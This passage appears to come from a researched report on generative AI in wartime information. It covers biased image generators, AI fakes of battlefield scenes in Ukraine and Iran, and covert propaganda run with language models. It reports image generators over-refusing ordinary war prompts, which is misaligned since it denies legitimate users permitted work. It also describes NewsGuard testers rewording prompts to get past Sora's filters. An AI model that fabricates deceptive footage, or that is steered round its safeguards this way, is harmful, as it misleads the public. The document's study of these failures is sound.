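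In some products, including DALL-E within ChatGPT, a language model first rewrites the user's short prompt into a longer one, which also influences the picture. Companies add filters that block certain words or pictures. Someone who sees only the finished picture often can't tell whether the captions, the rewritten prompt or the filters explain why a person is or isn't holding a rifle.

### WhatsApp's stickers

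In 2023 WhatsApp introduced a feature that draws cartoon stickers from a typed prompt. *The Guardian* tested it that November, a few weeks into the Gaza war. The prompts "Palestine", "Palestinian" and "Muslim boy Palestinian" returned pictures of boys with guns, according to Arab News' *WhatsApp’s sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including ‘Palestine’* (2023). Another test of "Palestine" produced a man with what looked like an AK-47. "Israeli boy" produced children reading and playing football. Mezha's *WhatsApp AI creates an image of a boy with a gun* (2023) reports that even "Israeli army" produced soldiers who were smiling or praying and carried no weapons.

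Meta, which owns WhatsApp, replied that it was addressing the issue, without identifying a specific fix. It added that it had warned at launch that the models could return inaccurate results, and that it would keep improving the feature.

These results are hard to dismiss because none of the prompts asked for a weapon, except perhaps "Israeli army", which didn't produce one. But the test was small and informal. Different users got different stickers from the same prompt, so a few examples can't show how often guns appeared. The prompts weren't properly paired either, since "Muslim boy Palestinian" mentions a religion and "Israeli boy" doesn't. A better test would generate several hundred stickers for "Palestinian boy" and "Israeli boy" and count the guns.

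### Who appears in generated wars

Later studies counted more carefully but used different prompts. Theodosiou, Papa and Markou (2026), in *Visualizing conflict*, gave DALL-E and DeepAI each of the captions from 28 photographs that *The Guardian* and Al Jazeera had published in the first months of the Gaza war. 178 journalism students in Cyprus rated the generated pictures for realism, aesthetics and impact, and the researchers analysed the ten highest-rated from each generator.

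Those 20 pictures showed civilians, mostly in clothing the researchers identified as Palestinian, such as thobes and hijabs. They also showed fires, explosions and ruined streets, but no Israeli soldiers, Hamas fighters or anyone else who might have caused the damage. Theodosiou and colleagues argue that such pictures invite sympathy while making it harder to understand who did what. They suspect that the training pictures lean towards humanitarian subjects and that the companies discourage depictions of identifiable political actors. Their own selection of pictures may also have contributed, because students asked about impact might well prefer a mother in the rubble to a line of tanks.

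WhatsApp's stickers therefore showed Palestinians as armed, while these pictures showed them as victims. The difference may come from the prompts as much as from the generators. A single word such as "Palestine" draws on different training pictures than a news caption about a bombed street does, so a developer could easily fix one stereotype and leave the other in place.

On 29 August 2024, Laba and colleagues made 200 pictures of the war in Ukraine from 23 prompts, using Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Of the 156 pictures with people in them, 66% showed soldiers, who were mostly men and conventionally good-looking. Dead and injured people, refugees and suffering children were often missing. Almost all the destruction shown was in cities, although much of the war has taken place in the countryside. The Ukrainian flag appeared in 28 pictures and the Russian flag in four. Zelensky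 usually appeared in close-up and Putin from further away, which Laba and colleagues think could make viewers feel closer to Zelensky.

Laba and colleagues call this view of the war sanitised, but it may be no more sanitised than press coverage. In one study they cite, dead or wounded people appeared in only 1–2% of the images on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. In another, 33% of Twitter pictures of a 2018 terrorist attack in Pakistan showed death. A generator trained mainly on newspaper images could leave out the dead even without a filter.

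The third study, *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), used more systematic prompts to compare the American generator Midjourney with Kandinsky, which is made by Sber, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state. Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked both generators for "a professional photo" of each of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns under attack, occupied or liberated, with either Russia or NATO responsible. NATO features heavily in Russian propaganda but has never attacked or occupied a Ukrainian city, so the NATO prompts tested how the generators handled fictional events.

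Midjourney drew shelling and missile strikes when the prompt mentioned an attack, but it drew intact, attractive cities with Orthodox churches when the prompt described places such as Mariupol and Popasna as "occupied by Russia". Russian forces had destroyed much of both cities, so a user who wanted an accurate illustration of occupied Mariupol would have got something close to Russian tourism advertising. The word "Russia" may have prompted the churches, while "occupied" may have had no strong link to ruins. Most photographs of these places may also have dated from before the invasion.

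Kandinsky drew ruins more consistently than Midjourney, usually in grey light and from above, as if from a drone. Neither generator drew many people. Midjourney put snow-capped mountains behind cities in southern Ukraine, where there are none.

All three studies examined still images from generators that are now out of date. Makhortykh and Bareikytė, who collected their images in March 2024, describe them as a historical benchmark. Newer generators produce far more realistic images, but we can't tell from that whether they show different people holding the guns.

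### Adobe Stock

Generated pictures of the Gaza war were on sale within weeks of its start. Adobe's stock image service, where publishers buy pictures to illustrate articles, had begun accepting AI-made images the year before. Contributors had to disclose their use of AI, as Cyber Daily's *AI-generated pictures of the Israel-Hamas war being sold by Adobe* (2023) explains. They received 33% of the revenue, or between 33 cents and $26.40 per download. A search for "Israel-Palestine conflict" returned almost 1,000 results, and most of those on the first few pages were AI-made, according to TechSpot's *AI-generated images from Israel-Hamas conflict sold on Adobe Stock*.

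The Australian outlet Crikey, which broke the story, found that the first result for "Palestine" was a realistic picture of a missile attack on a city, titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI". A handful of small news sites, blogs and newsletters had used the picture without saying that it was AI-made. VICE's *Adobe Is Selling Fake AI-Generated Images of Violence in Gaza and Israel* noted that it closely resembled real photographs of Israeli air strikes on Gaza. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney, the regional German news site *Nordhessen-Journal* also published AI-made pictures of the war, presumably believing that they were real stock photographs.

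The contributor had included the words "generative AI" in the picture's title, but a blog that uses the picture doesn't automatically show its title from Adobe's website. Adobe later barred contributors from giving AI images titles that imply they show real news events. This makes buyers less likely to make mistakes, but readers still see no label if a publisher leaves it out.

Stock photography has always included staged scenes. Few readers care whether the nurse in a picture about hospital funding is a model, but they do care whether a particular building was bombed. For this reason, Brilli, Gemini and Spaggiari study the Adobe case in *Generic War Imaginaries*, asking how such pictures change what an image can document.

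### "All Eyes on Rafah"

The most widely shared generated picture of any of these wars didn't look much like a photograph. On 26 May 2024 an Israeli air strike killed dozens of displaced people in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The next day the picture began to spread on Instagram. It showed rows of tents stretching towards mountains, some of them arranged to spell "All Eyes on Rafah". DW's *All eyes on Rafah* (2024) reported that more than 47 million accounts shared it. The Malaysian user who posted it had used a template feature that let others add it to their own profiles in moments.

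The viral "All Eyes on Rafah" image showed a refugee camp arranged in a way no real camp could be, but Quartz noted that Instagram hadn't labeled it as AI-generated. According to 404 Media's *Viral ‘All Eyes on Rafah’ Image Came From Facebook Group*, another Malaysian artist had posted a version in February with an AI watermark, which was missing from the one that went viral. The image also showed snowy mountains, much like those Midjourney put in southern Ukraine, although Rafah has no such mountains.

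Supporters of the picture can point out that it could spread in ways photographs couldn't. 404 Media's *All Eyes on Rafah’s Virality Creates Market for AI Spam About Palestine* describes how Instagram and Facebook regularly hid real images of death and suffering in Gaza behind content filters. A picture without blood or bodies didn't trigger those filters, and people could share it without upsetting their friends. It also made no false claim about a particular event, since it worked as a poster and used the tents to display the slogan.

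Critics thought the picture was too clean. Oscar and Fahd (2024), in *All Eyes on Rafah*, ask why an AI-made image caught the world's attention when photographers were risking their lives to take thousands of real ones in Gaza. The generated image showed tidy rows of tents and nothing about what had happened or to whom, whereas a photograph of the burned camp would have been evidence about the strike.

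This criticism is strongest if people shared the picture instead of a photograph. We can't tell from the 47 million shares whether they did. Many of those people might otherwise have shared nothing, and some may have then looked up what had happened in Rafah. No one seems to have measured either. There is better evidence of a different harm. 404 Media found that the picture's success set off a boom in AI-made imitations on Facebook and Instagram, many of them spam, which competed for attention with real images from Gaza.

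Both pro-Palestinian activists and Israelis used such pictures. *Gaza and the rise of synthetic militarism* (Kuntsman and Stein, 2026) examines how Israelis and their supporters used synthetic images as political tools in the same war.

### Filters that refuse too much

Companies use filters to try to control what their generators produce. A filter may check the prompt, the finished picture or both. It can block requests from people with good reasons for wanting a picture of a war, and it can allow requests from people who want to deceive.

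Adobe's image generator Firefly over-refused in the 2024 tests by Laba and colleagues. It rejected more than half of their 23 prompts, including one that simply asked for a scene from the war. When it did respond, it often showed people in peaceful settings with no sign of a conflict. Stable Diffusion refused nothing. Midjourney refused five prompts, all about Putin's or Zelensky's part in the war.

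Firefly's refusals were also uneven. The researchers report that it accepted at least four of the seven prompts written from a Ukrainian perspective but only one of the seven written from a Russian perspective. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper describes a Firefly picture for a Russian-perspective prompt that it lists as refused. The prompts also differed in ways other than perspective. Still, the pattern looks like the one-sided refusal that Abboud and colleagues found in language models.

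Kandinsky's refusals were more clearly political. It rejected every prompt that contained the word "Ukraine", so the study excluded those. It refused 49% of the remaining prompts, including every one about a Russian attack on a Ukrainian city, although such attacks had happened. It did draw some NATO attacks, which had not. A general rule against violence would have blocked both. But the filter didn't consistently follow the Kremlin's line, since it also blocked some prompts about cities "liberated by Russia".

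### Filters that refuse too little

Most tests of the opposite failure come from NewsGuard. In October 2025 its analysts asked Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, for videos based on 20 false claims from recent news. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI's Sora* that it made videos for 16 of the claims, 11 at the first attempt and the rest after the analysts reworded the request. Few of the claims concerned a war, but one was that Pakistan had sent Iran ten Chinese-made fighter jets. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

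Sora refused to make videos of four claims, including one that Israel had staged an attack on a British synagogue. NewsGuard couldn't tell why it refused those and not others. OpenAI's rules also barred violent scenes and depictions of public figures who hadn't consented. An indirect description of Zelensky got past the rule on public figures on 10 October but not on the 15th or 16th, so a filter may already have changed by the time a test of it is published.

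Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro did worse. *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) tested it on 30 false claims, including five about conflict in the Middle East and five from Russian operations. The generator produced an image for every claim on the first attempt. The result isn't directly comparable with Sora's, because NewsGuard left named officials out of the Sora test and included them here. In three cases the generator also added convincing details that nobody had requested. For example, it included a real presenter from an American news channel when asked for a broadcast in which the channel reported an Israeli threat to kill two commentators.

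xAI's generators have had looser limits for longer. In August 2024 NewsGuard (2024) found the image generator in Grok at least 35% more likely than DALL-E or Midjourney to produce false news pictures on request. Its successor, Grok Imagine, made fake photographs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with all five politicians in a test from February 2026, Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu among them, according to SpaceDaily. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 prompts on four video generators, including Sora and Google's Veo. Ynet's *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows* reports that they produced antisemitic or extremist videos in at least 40% of tests.

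The newest tests concern the American midterm elections of November 2026, not war, but they involve much the same filters. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested image generators in the spring and again in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had clearly improved. That company seems to have been OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes ChatGPT responding to requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons, where it had sometimes produced realistic fakes before. Meta AI, by contrast, made a fake presidential order that it had refused to make in April.

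In the same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. Both results can be right if the filter covers staged ballot fraud better than smears against candidates. In that case, progress on elections may be weak evidence of how the same product handles a fake air strike.

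Partial refusals are weak safeguards too. Ahmed describes a generator that drew the requested scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. A second company's generator put the ballots back when asked.

None of these tests measures both how often a generator fulfills deceptive requests and how often it refuses ordinary ones. NewsGuard tests only deceptive requests, so a generator that refused everything would get a perfect score. The academic studies count refusals of ordinary war prompts but don't measure how much deception the same filters stop. A useful test would give the same generator both kinds of request.

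Even then, no filter could sort every request correctly, because the deception often happens after the picture is made. A teacher and a propagandist might both ask for a picture of a bombed apartment block in Kharkiv, and the propagandist adds the false date and place later. Filters have more information to work with when the request includes something that would make the picture pass as evidence, such as a broadcaster's logo, an official letterhead or a living politician's face. For the apartment block, ChatGPT's switch to cartoons might be better than refusal, since a drawing would serve most teachers but be of little use to someone faking battlefield footage.

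## Fabricated battlefield footage and machine-written propaganda

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It was a deepfake, an AI-made video of a real person saying something he never said. It was poorly made, as Zelensky's head looked too big for his body, which barely moved, and the voice was too deep. The hackers also put the same message in the channel's live news ticker. Copies of the video spread on Telegram, Facebook, YouTube and the Russian network VKontakte, and Facebook and YouTube soon began removing them.

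The video might have failed even if it had been better made. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a fake surrender video, and Zelensky, who had an enormous audience, posted a denial the same day.

A fake of an anonymous soldier avoids both problems, because there is no real person to deny it. Such fakes have also become much easier to make. The false images that spread in 2022 were mostly photoshopped pictures or mislabelled clips from games, films and earlier events. Dale's *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* describes the same kind of material spreading during the 2026 Iran war, alongside high-quality AI video made to order.

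### Flag-raising videos

Organisations that map the front line in Ukraine can't visit most of it, so they rely on geolocation. An analyst works out where a clip was filmed by matching its roofs, roads and trees to satellite images. If the clip shows Russian soldiers standing openly in a village, the analyst has some reason to mark Russian troops there.

By September 2025, Russian units had started slipping a few soldiers into villages to raise a flag for the camera and make them look captured. Russian sources later used AI to add soldiers and flags to footage of villages that no Russian soldier had entered, according to *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that publishes daily maps of the front.

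The village in these videos is usually real. ISW thinks Russian sources film front-line settlements specifically to give the AI models footage to work from. An analyst who checks the location will find that it is correct, and some bloggers include a map that helps confirm it. Only the soldier and the flag are fake, so an analyst has to examine those.

The additions often look wrong. In a clip from July, supposedly filmed at Bilyi Kolodyaz in the Kharkiv region, an oversized soldier vanishes. In another from August, a flag melts into a roof. The makers hide these errors by zooming, panning and cutting away quickly, and they mix altered scenes with authentic ones in the same montage.

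ISW counted 35 suspected fake videos from June to August 2026: eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten as altered, with high confidence. ISW included the others mainly on its analysts' judgement. The analysts note that the software sometimes misses alterations a trained person can see. It can also flag unaltered videos. The true number could well be higher, because the count excludes fakes convincing enough to go unnoticed.

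The clips continued in the autumn, when Russia's defence ministry circulated footage of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, a city in the Donetsk region. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group, noticed that the flag suddenly hung from the pole by a different edge. Ukrainian forces still held positions in the city nearly three weeks after Putin announced its capture, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that ISW also cited a 15 November clip of a supposed Russian artillery strike in Druzhkivka as AI-doctored.

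Detection software linked some of the summer videos to OpenAI's Sora and to Seedance, a generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and planned to end developers' access on 24 September. The later clips suggest that Sora's withdrawal did little to stop people from fabricating footage.

### Fooling the generals or fooling the public

ISW suggests that the units' motive may be to convince their superiors that they have met their deadlines, or to make exaggerated claims more believable to the public.

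The case of Russia's 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade fits the first motive. In March 2026, a Ukrainian military observer reported that the brigade's army command had caught it exaggerating how much ground it held. Over the summer, a Russian military blogger used suspected AI footage in posts crediting the brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres ahead of the actual front. In June, the Ukrainian general Oleksandr Bakulin said that Russian commanders had already reported the capture of Kostyantynivka, where fighting continued. His remark appeared in United24 Media, which belongs to the Ukrainian government.

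Three Russian commanders have reportedly lost their posts over such videos. A source that covers Russia's northern forces claimed in July that a general had dismissed the head of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of its battalion commanders after the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip. In December the military analyst Rob Lee described another dismissal, of a regiment commander near Dobropillya. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) relays ISW's caution that this second report may not be true and could be an isolated case. A dismissal also would not prove that the commander had fooled his superiors. The general may have objected only to the public embarrassment, since several pro-war Russian bloggers had mocked the clips.

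Good evidence also supports the second motive. On 3 July, Putin held a staged meeting with commanders and made exaggerated claims about Kostyantynivka. At least four suspected fake videos of flags in the city appeared that day and the next. On 4 July, according to Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov, Putin stressed the city's capture in a call with President Trump. But ISW gives no evidence that Trump saw the videos or that they affected his view of the war.

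Russian sources have also used AI to dispute Ukrainian gains. On 12 August, Zelensky announced that a counteroffensive had liberated 26 settlements. On 14 and 15 August, a Russian blogger posted flag footage from nearly 30 places and described it as a response to recent Ukrainian flag footage. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that some of the blogger's footage was probably made or altered with AI and that some was old but presented as new. It also judged that a flag video from the village of Oskil was probably altered. The nearest Russian position it could confirm was 17 kilometres away.

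ISW describes the production of these clips as a grassroots effort by some units and bloggers, and their use as part of a deliberate campaign to make Russian victory look inevitable. Both can be true if a regiment makes a video to please a general and the defence ministry then reposts it.

BBC News Ukraine's sources in the Ukrainian command said that Russian units still relied mainly on sending in small groups, and turned to AI when even those groups couldn't get through.

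### Claims from the two governments

The Ukrainian and Russian governments each have reasons to call the other's footage fake. In the spring of 2026, a video appeared to show Ukrainian paratroopers surrendering in the village of Piskunivka. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, said the video was AI-made and cited research by the detection company Sensity AI that found more than 1,000 synthetic videos aimed at soldiers, civilians and Western audiences. The center describes the videos as part of a structured Russian system, but their number alone is not enough evidence for that.

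On 18 July, Russia's defence ministry made the reverse accusation, claiming that a video of a Ukrainian flag over a building in Kostyantynivka was AI-generated. The source is RT's *МО* (2026), a Russian state media report. The ministry is a weak authority on this because it has reposted altered flag videos itself.

A clearer case of a fake that served Ukraine came in June 2023, when radio and television stations in Russian regions near the border broadcast an address in which a fake Putin declared martial law. The Kremlin blamed hackers. Putin could deny the address at once, as Zelensky could with the deepfake of him. Less prominent politicians may find that harder. In August 2026, NewsGuard reported on deepfakes of Ukrainian lawmakers.

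### Fakes of the 2026 Iran war

EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, who wrote on 4 March 2026, five days into the war, that it "might have already broken the record" for viral AI-made videos and images in a conflict. Sardarizadeh checks such material professionally, so the judgement deserves some weight, but it was an early impression rather than a count.

*The New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI fakes in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Together they reached millions of people.

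Brookings (2026) counted more than 5,000 Community Notes on X that had mentioned AI since the war began. Such notes made up 7% to 8% of all notes over two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 American election. However, the increase had begun before the war, and a note that mentions AI may be wrong about its use. The search terms also included "bot", so the count would have included notes that only called an account a bot.

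The Israeli Internet Association analysed 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations during the war of June 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that about a fifth of the false items were AI-made, while over 70% were real material presented with the wrong time, place or context. The AI share may have been higher in 2026, but no comparable figure seems to exist. Mislabelled footage remained common. One clip that supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the American embassy in Riyadh was of an earlier car accident in the city.

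Many of the fakes exaggerated Iran's success by showing missiles hitting the Tel Aviv skyline, a huge explosion at the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, or the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the ship, while the United States said the attack had failed. AAP's *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict* describes two pictures posted by an X account of handcuffed American soldiers under Iranian flags, both still carrying the logo of Google's Gemini. The fakes often looked like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles, while real footage of strikes is usually distant and dark.

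Fabricated footage was often set near real events. Iran hit a terminal at Dubai airport, and authentic videos showed smoke near the Burj Khalifa, which made the fake explosion more believable.

Like the flag videos, false satellite images show invented events in real places. *The Tehran Times* image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar was an altered picture from Google Earth. Investigators could normally compare such an image with a new one from a commercial satellite, but Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of imaging satellites, had extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Some social media accounts also posed as independent analysts and posted AI-made satellite images as their own findings.

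The supply of genuine footage may affect how many fakes spread. According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, fact-checkers who looked for recycled images when Israel first struck Iran in June 2025 found none, because people in Iran were posting so much authentic footage. AI-made scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv appeared soon after Iran retaliated. In 2026, Iran's internet shutdowns kept people there from posting much of what they saw and filmed.

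Fakes also reached professional newsrooms. *Der Spiegel* removed several pictures of the war that were very likely AI-generated. The pictures came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German picture databases through a French agency. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without disclosing their source.

### Which side the fakes favoured

Most AI fakes in this war favoured Iran, according to Cyabra, an analytics firm founded in Israel. The firm's origin calls for some caution, but the examples that journalists found elsewhere show the same pattern. Iran was also much weaker militarily and had more to gain from invented victories.

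Other fakes targeted the Iranian government. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) describes fabricated or altered images that seemed intended to suggest panic and collapse within the state. PolitiFact noted that in the June 2025 war, too, accounts supporting each side shared AI imagery.

Fakes that help Iran can come from outside the country. Tuquero (2026) reports that many of the accounts spreading misinformation have no known link to the Iranian government. Some posted from India and Pakistan, apparently for money. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS says it is hard to tell whether accounts that use AI to promote the government's story belong to sincere supporters or contractors.

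The Iranian state made or shared some fakes. In June 2025, its media posted an AI-made picture of a downed American-built F-35 jet. Nearly a month into the 2026 war, The New York Times' *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war* reported that state outlets and covert operatives often used generative tools. But Emerson Brooking of DFRLab says Iran's covert propaganda is rarely invented outright, although it is biased and hides its source.

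American officials had their own interest in stressing Iranian fakery. In March, Trump called Iran "a country based on disinformation", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cited the pictures of the burning aircraft carrier, which were indeed fake. But Brooking warned that the White House seemed increasingly ready to blame Iranian disinformation for any setback in the war.

### Official accounts, satire and deception

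Iran's Lego cartoons are open satire, whereas a fake satellite image persuades only people who think it is real. Several posts from official accounts are harder to classify.

After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's bloodstained schoolbag. A detector found that the picture contained the hidden watermark Google's AI tools add to their images. The deaths were real, but the picture was fabricated evidence of them. The embassy could have used an image openly presented as an illustration to make people feel the loss, but the picture it posted looked like a photograph from the scene.

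The Israeli prime minister's account posted a 72-second video in which Netanyahu seemed to urge Iranians, in Persian, to take to the streets and overthrow their government. The footage was real, but the voice was AI-generated, and Netanyahu doesn't speak Persian. The message was presumably his own, which makes the video closer to dubbing than to the Zelensky deepfake, but viewers could easily believe they were hearing him speak Persian.

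The White House's war videos mostly used real footage, and Brooking told the Reuters Institute that they used AI only periodically. One opened with a scene from the video game *Call of Duty* and then cut to American strikes. According to PBS, it had more than 50 million views before it came down. Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026) reported that experts thought the campaign was aimed mainly at young men. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch fears that presenting war as a game makes civilian deaths seem unreal and encourages more violence. Objections like his are more common than complaints that the videos deceive.

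Trump's own posts are the most ambiguous. In August 2026, he shared an AI video that appeared to show American forces bombing Kharg Island, the site of Iran's main oil terminal. *Trump Shares AI Video* (Walker, 2026) reports that it wasn't clear whether he thought it was real. On 15 November, he posted an AI video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway. Fact-checkers had identified that video as AI-made when it was on TikTok in April (Willis, 2026, *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*). Whatever Trump intended, viewers could reasonably take a president's post about a bombing as an announcement.

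Clear labels would help with posts like these but may not cancel the effect of a picture. Alexios Mantzarlis, founder of Indicator, argues that people scrolling quickly keep a vague impression of AI content whether or not it looks realistic.

### Posting for money

Some accounts make war videos for money. X pays users partly according to how many people see their posts, though since March 2026 it has suspended payments to accounts that post undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict. X also said that one man in Pakistan was behind 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-made war videos. Many had been renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar the day before the war began.

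In *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, Tuquero (2026) found 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted videos of invented American soldiers. Together, the accounts had 174,000 followers, and the videos had 29.6 million views. In a typical video, a soldier cries, tells her parents not to worry, and asks viewers to follow the account. Visual errors include gibberish name tags and a uniform marked "U.S." with three full stops. Some of the videos had AI labels, but commenters still seemed to believe them.

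The platforms removed the accounts after PolitiFact asked about them, but more appeared. In October 2026, *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) described a Facebook page called "America's Honor" that had gained 113,000 followers since its first post in July. In one clip, the page's soldier tells viewers not to scroll past and imagines his mother losing "the boy she raised".

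It isn't always clear how the accounts make money. Facebook said the pages PolitiFact had flagged were not earning money through its payment schemes. Some accounts direct viewers to other sites. The page "Brave Marine" linked to a maritime job-listings site whose registered telephone number had previously appeared in fraud campaigns. An invented servicewoman named Jessica Foster, with a million Instagram followers, sold fetish content on another site.

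These videos rarely make checkable claims about the war, such as who holds a village. They may still affect how people feel about it, and they distress military families, who have to work out whether the frightened soldiers on their screens are real. These families had reason to be afraid, since the American military had lost 13 service members by mid-April. Videos can also be used in ways their makers didn't intend. The clip of praying soldiers had been on TikTok for seven months when a president used it.

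### Covert text operations

Language models have a less visible role in propaganda, writing posts and articles for people who hide who they are. Most of what is known about this comes from the companies that run the models, which can see some of what such users type. OpenAI's first detailed report, in May 2024, named five operations:

- Doppelgänger, from Russia, wrote comments in five languages and translated articles.
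- Bad Grammar, also from Russia, wrote short political comments for Telegram and used the models to fix the code that posted them.
- The International Union of Virtual Media, from Iran, wrote and translated long articles for its websites.
- STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm, wrote articles and comments, many of them about the war in Gaza.
- Spamouflage, from China, wrote posts in several languages and researched activity on social media.

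OpenAI rated the campaigns' reach on a scale from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2, meaning that they posted on several platforms but didn't spread to real communities. Newspapers later reported that Israel's diaspora ministry had commissioned STOIC's campaign, which the ministry denied.

Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of Gemini use by the influence operations it had identified. They used it for research, translation and tailoring messages to particular audiences. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake political accounts for several clients. The operation used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral.

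Propaganda operations usually had small audiences before language models existed. Alimardani co-wrote a study of 9.3 million tweets that Iranian operations posted between 2008 and 2020, and over 86% of the Arabic ones got no response. A language model can write a thousand good comments in an hour, but those operations probably lacked interested readers more than fluent text.

Fake personas may be more effective when they have a posting history. In March 2026, researchers at Clemson University identified about 60 accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Their personas included Latina women in Texas and California and people from the British Isles, and they posted about immigration or Scottish independence. After the strikes of 28 February, they switched to defending Iran. Also in March, Meta announced that it had removed 294 Instagram accounts and a few Facebook accounts and pages from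 another Iran-linked operation, whose personas included a political scientist and a women's rights activist. Tuquero describes both networks but doesn't say whether AI models wrote their posts.

A third network, which Meta removed in August, did use AI to generate political content, impersonated Americans, and had gained nearly 80,000 followers, according to OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026). Most of these operations attract fewer followers, although followers can be fake and may never read a post.

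The companies' reports probably understate the problem. They cover only the operations that the companies caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. Propagandists who run open-weight models on their own computers never appear in a developer's logs. The companies also have an interest in showing that they are vigilant and that little harm resulted.

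## Real evidence dismissed as AI-generated

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2018). They noted that such denials become more believable as people learn more about deepfakes. Even accurate warnings about fake war footage therefore make real footage easier to deny.

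### Whether the denials work

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). In five survey experiments, 15,287 American adults read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals. Some then saw a response, invented for the study, in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation.

The false denial raised support for the politician by about 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations after written reports. A shift of 0.2 would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 58th. The denial worked better than apologising or staying silent, and it didn't lower people's general trust in the media. Denials mostly failed when the evidence was on video.

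The video result may not hold for war footage today. A first version of the study was online by August 2023, when few people had seen a realistic AI-made video of a battle. Participants could also recognise a politician's face and voice, but few viewers of war footage would know a street in southern Iran.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and the pharmacy next to it. The war had just begun, and the school was sending its pupils home. Airwars (2026), a British group that investigates civilian deaths, reports that many bereaved parents said they had half an hour's notice or less. A surviving teacher said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

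Most reports call it a girls' school, but boys had classes on the ground floor and girls upstairs. More boys than girls died, so the common description of the victims as more than a hundred girls is wrong. The published death tolls differ:

- Iranian state television reported 40 dead within hours. The next day, an education ministry official put the number of students killed at 149.
- Iranian authorities then gave a total of 168, the figure in Full Fact's early report.
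- On 9 April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the total to 156: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.
- An AFP story in the Danish newspaper B.T., *Trump sår tvivl om USA's ansvar i missilangreb på iransk skole* (2026), cites Iranian state media for a total of 155. The breakdown is the same without the fetus.
- Airwars counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A passage of the same record that seems out of date gives a minimum of 152, including 117 children.
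- Democracy Now!, an American news programme, gives at least 121 schoolchildren and 26 teachers.
- Reuters' *Trump casts doubt on US striking Iran school on war’s first day* (2026) gives more than 175 children and teachers.
- Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, cite Iranian authorities for around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren.

The totals between 155 and 157 are the most credible, because they came after investigators matched remains to names. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first. The authorities also lowered their own figure, which they would have had little reason to do if they were inflating it for propaganda.

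### Who was responsible

The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. PolitiFact interviewed an investigator whose team had checked a video of a missile landing beside the school. The team ruled out that the video was filmed at another time or place and found no sign of AI or other alteration. The video doesn't show the strike on the school, but it does show a large plume of smoke rising from the school's vicinity. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks, told Democracy Now! that footage of a second wave of strikes shows the profile of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, among the warring parties, only the United States had.

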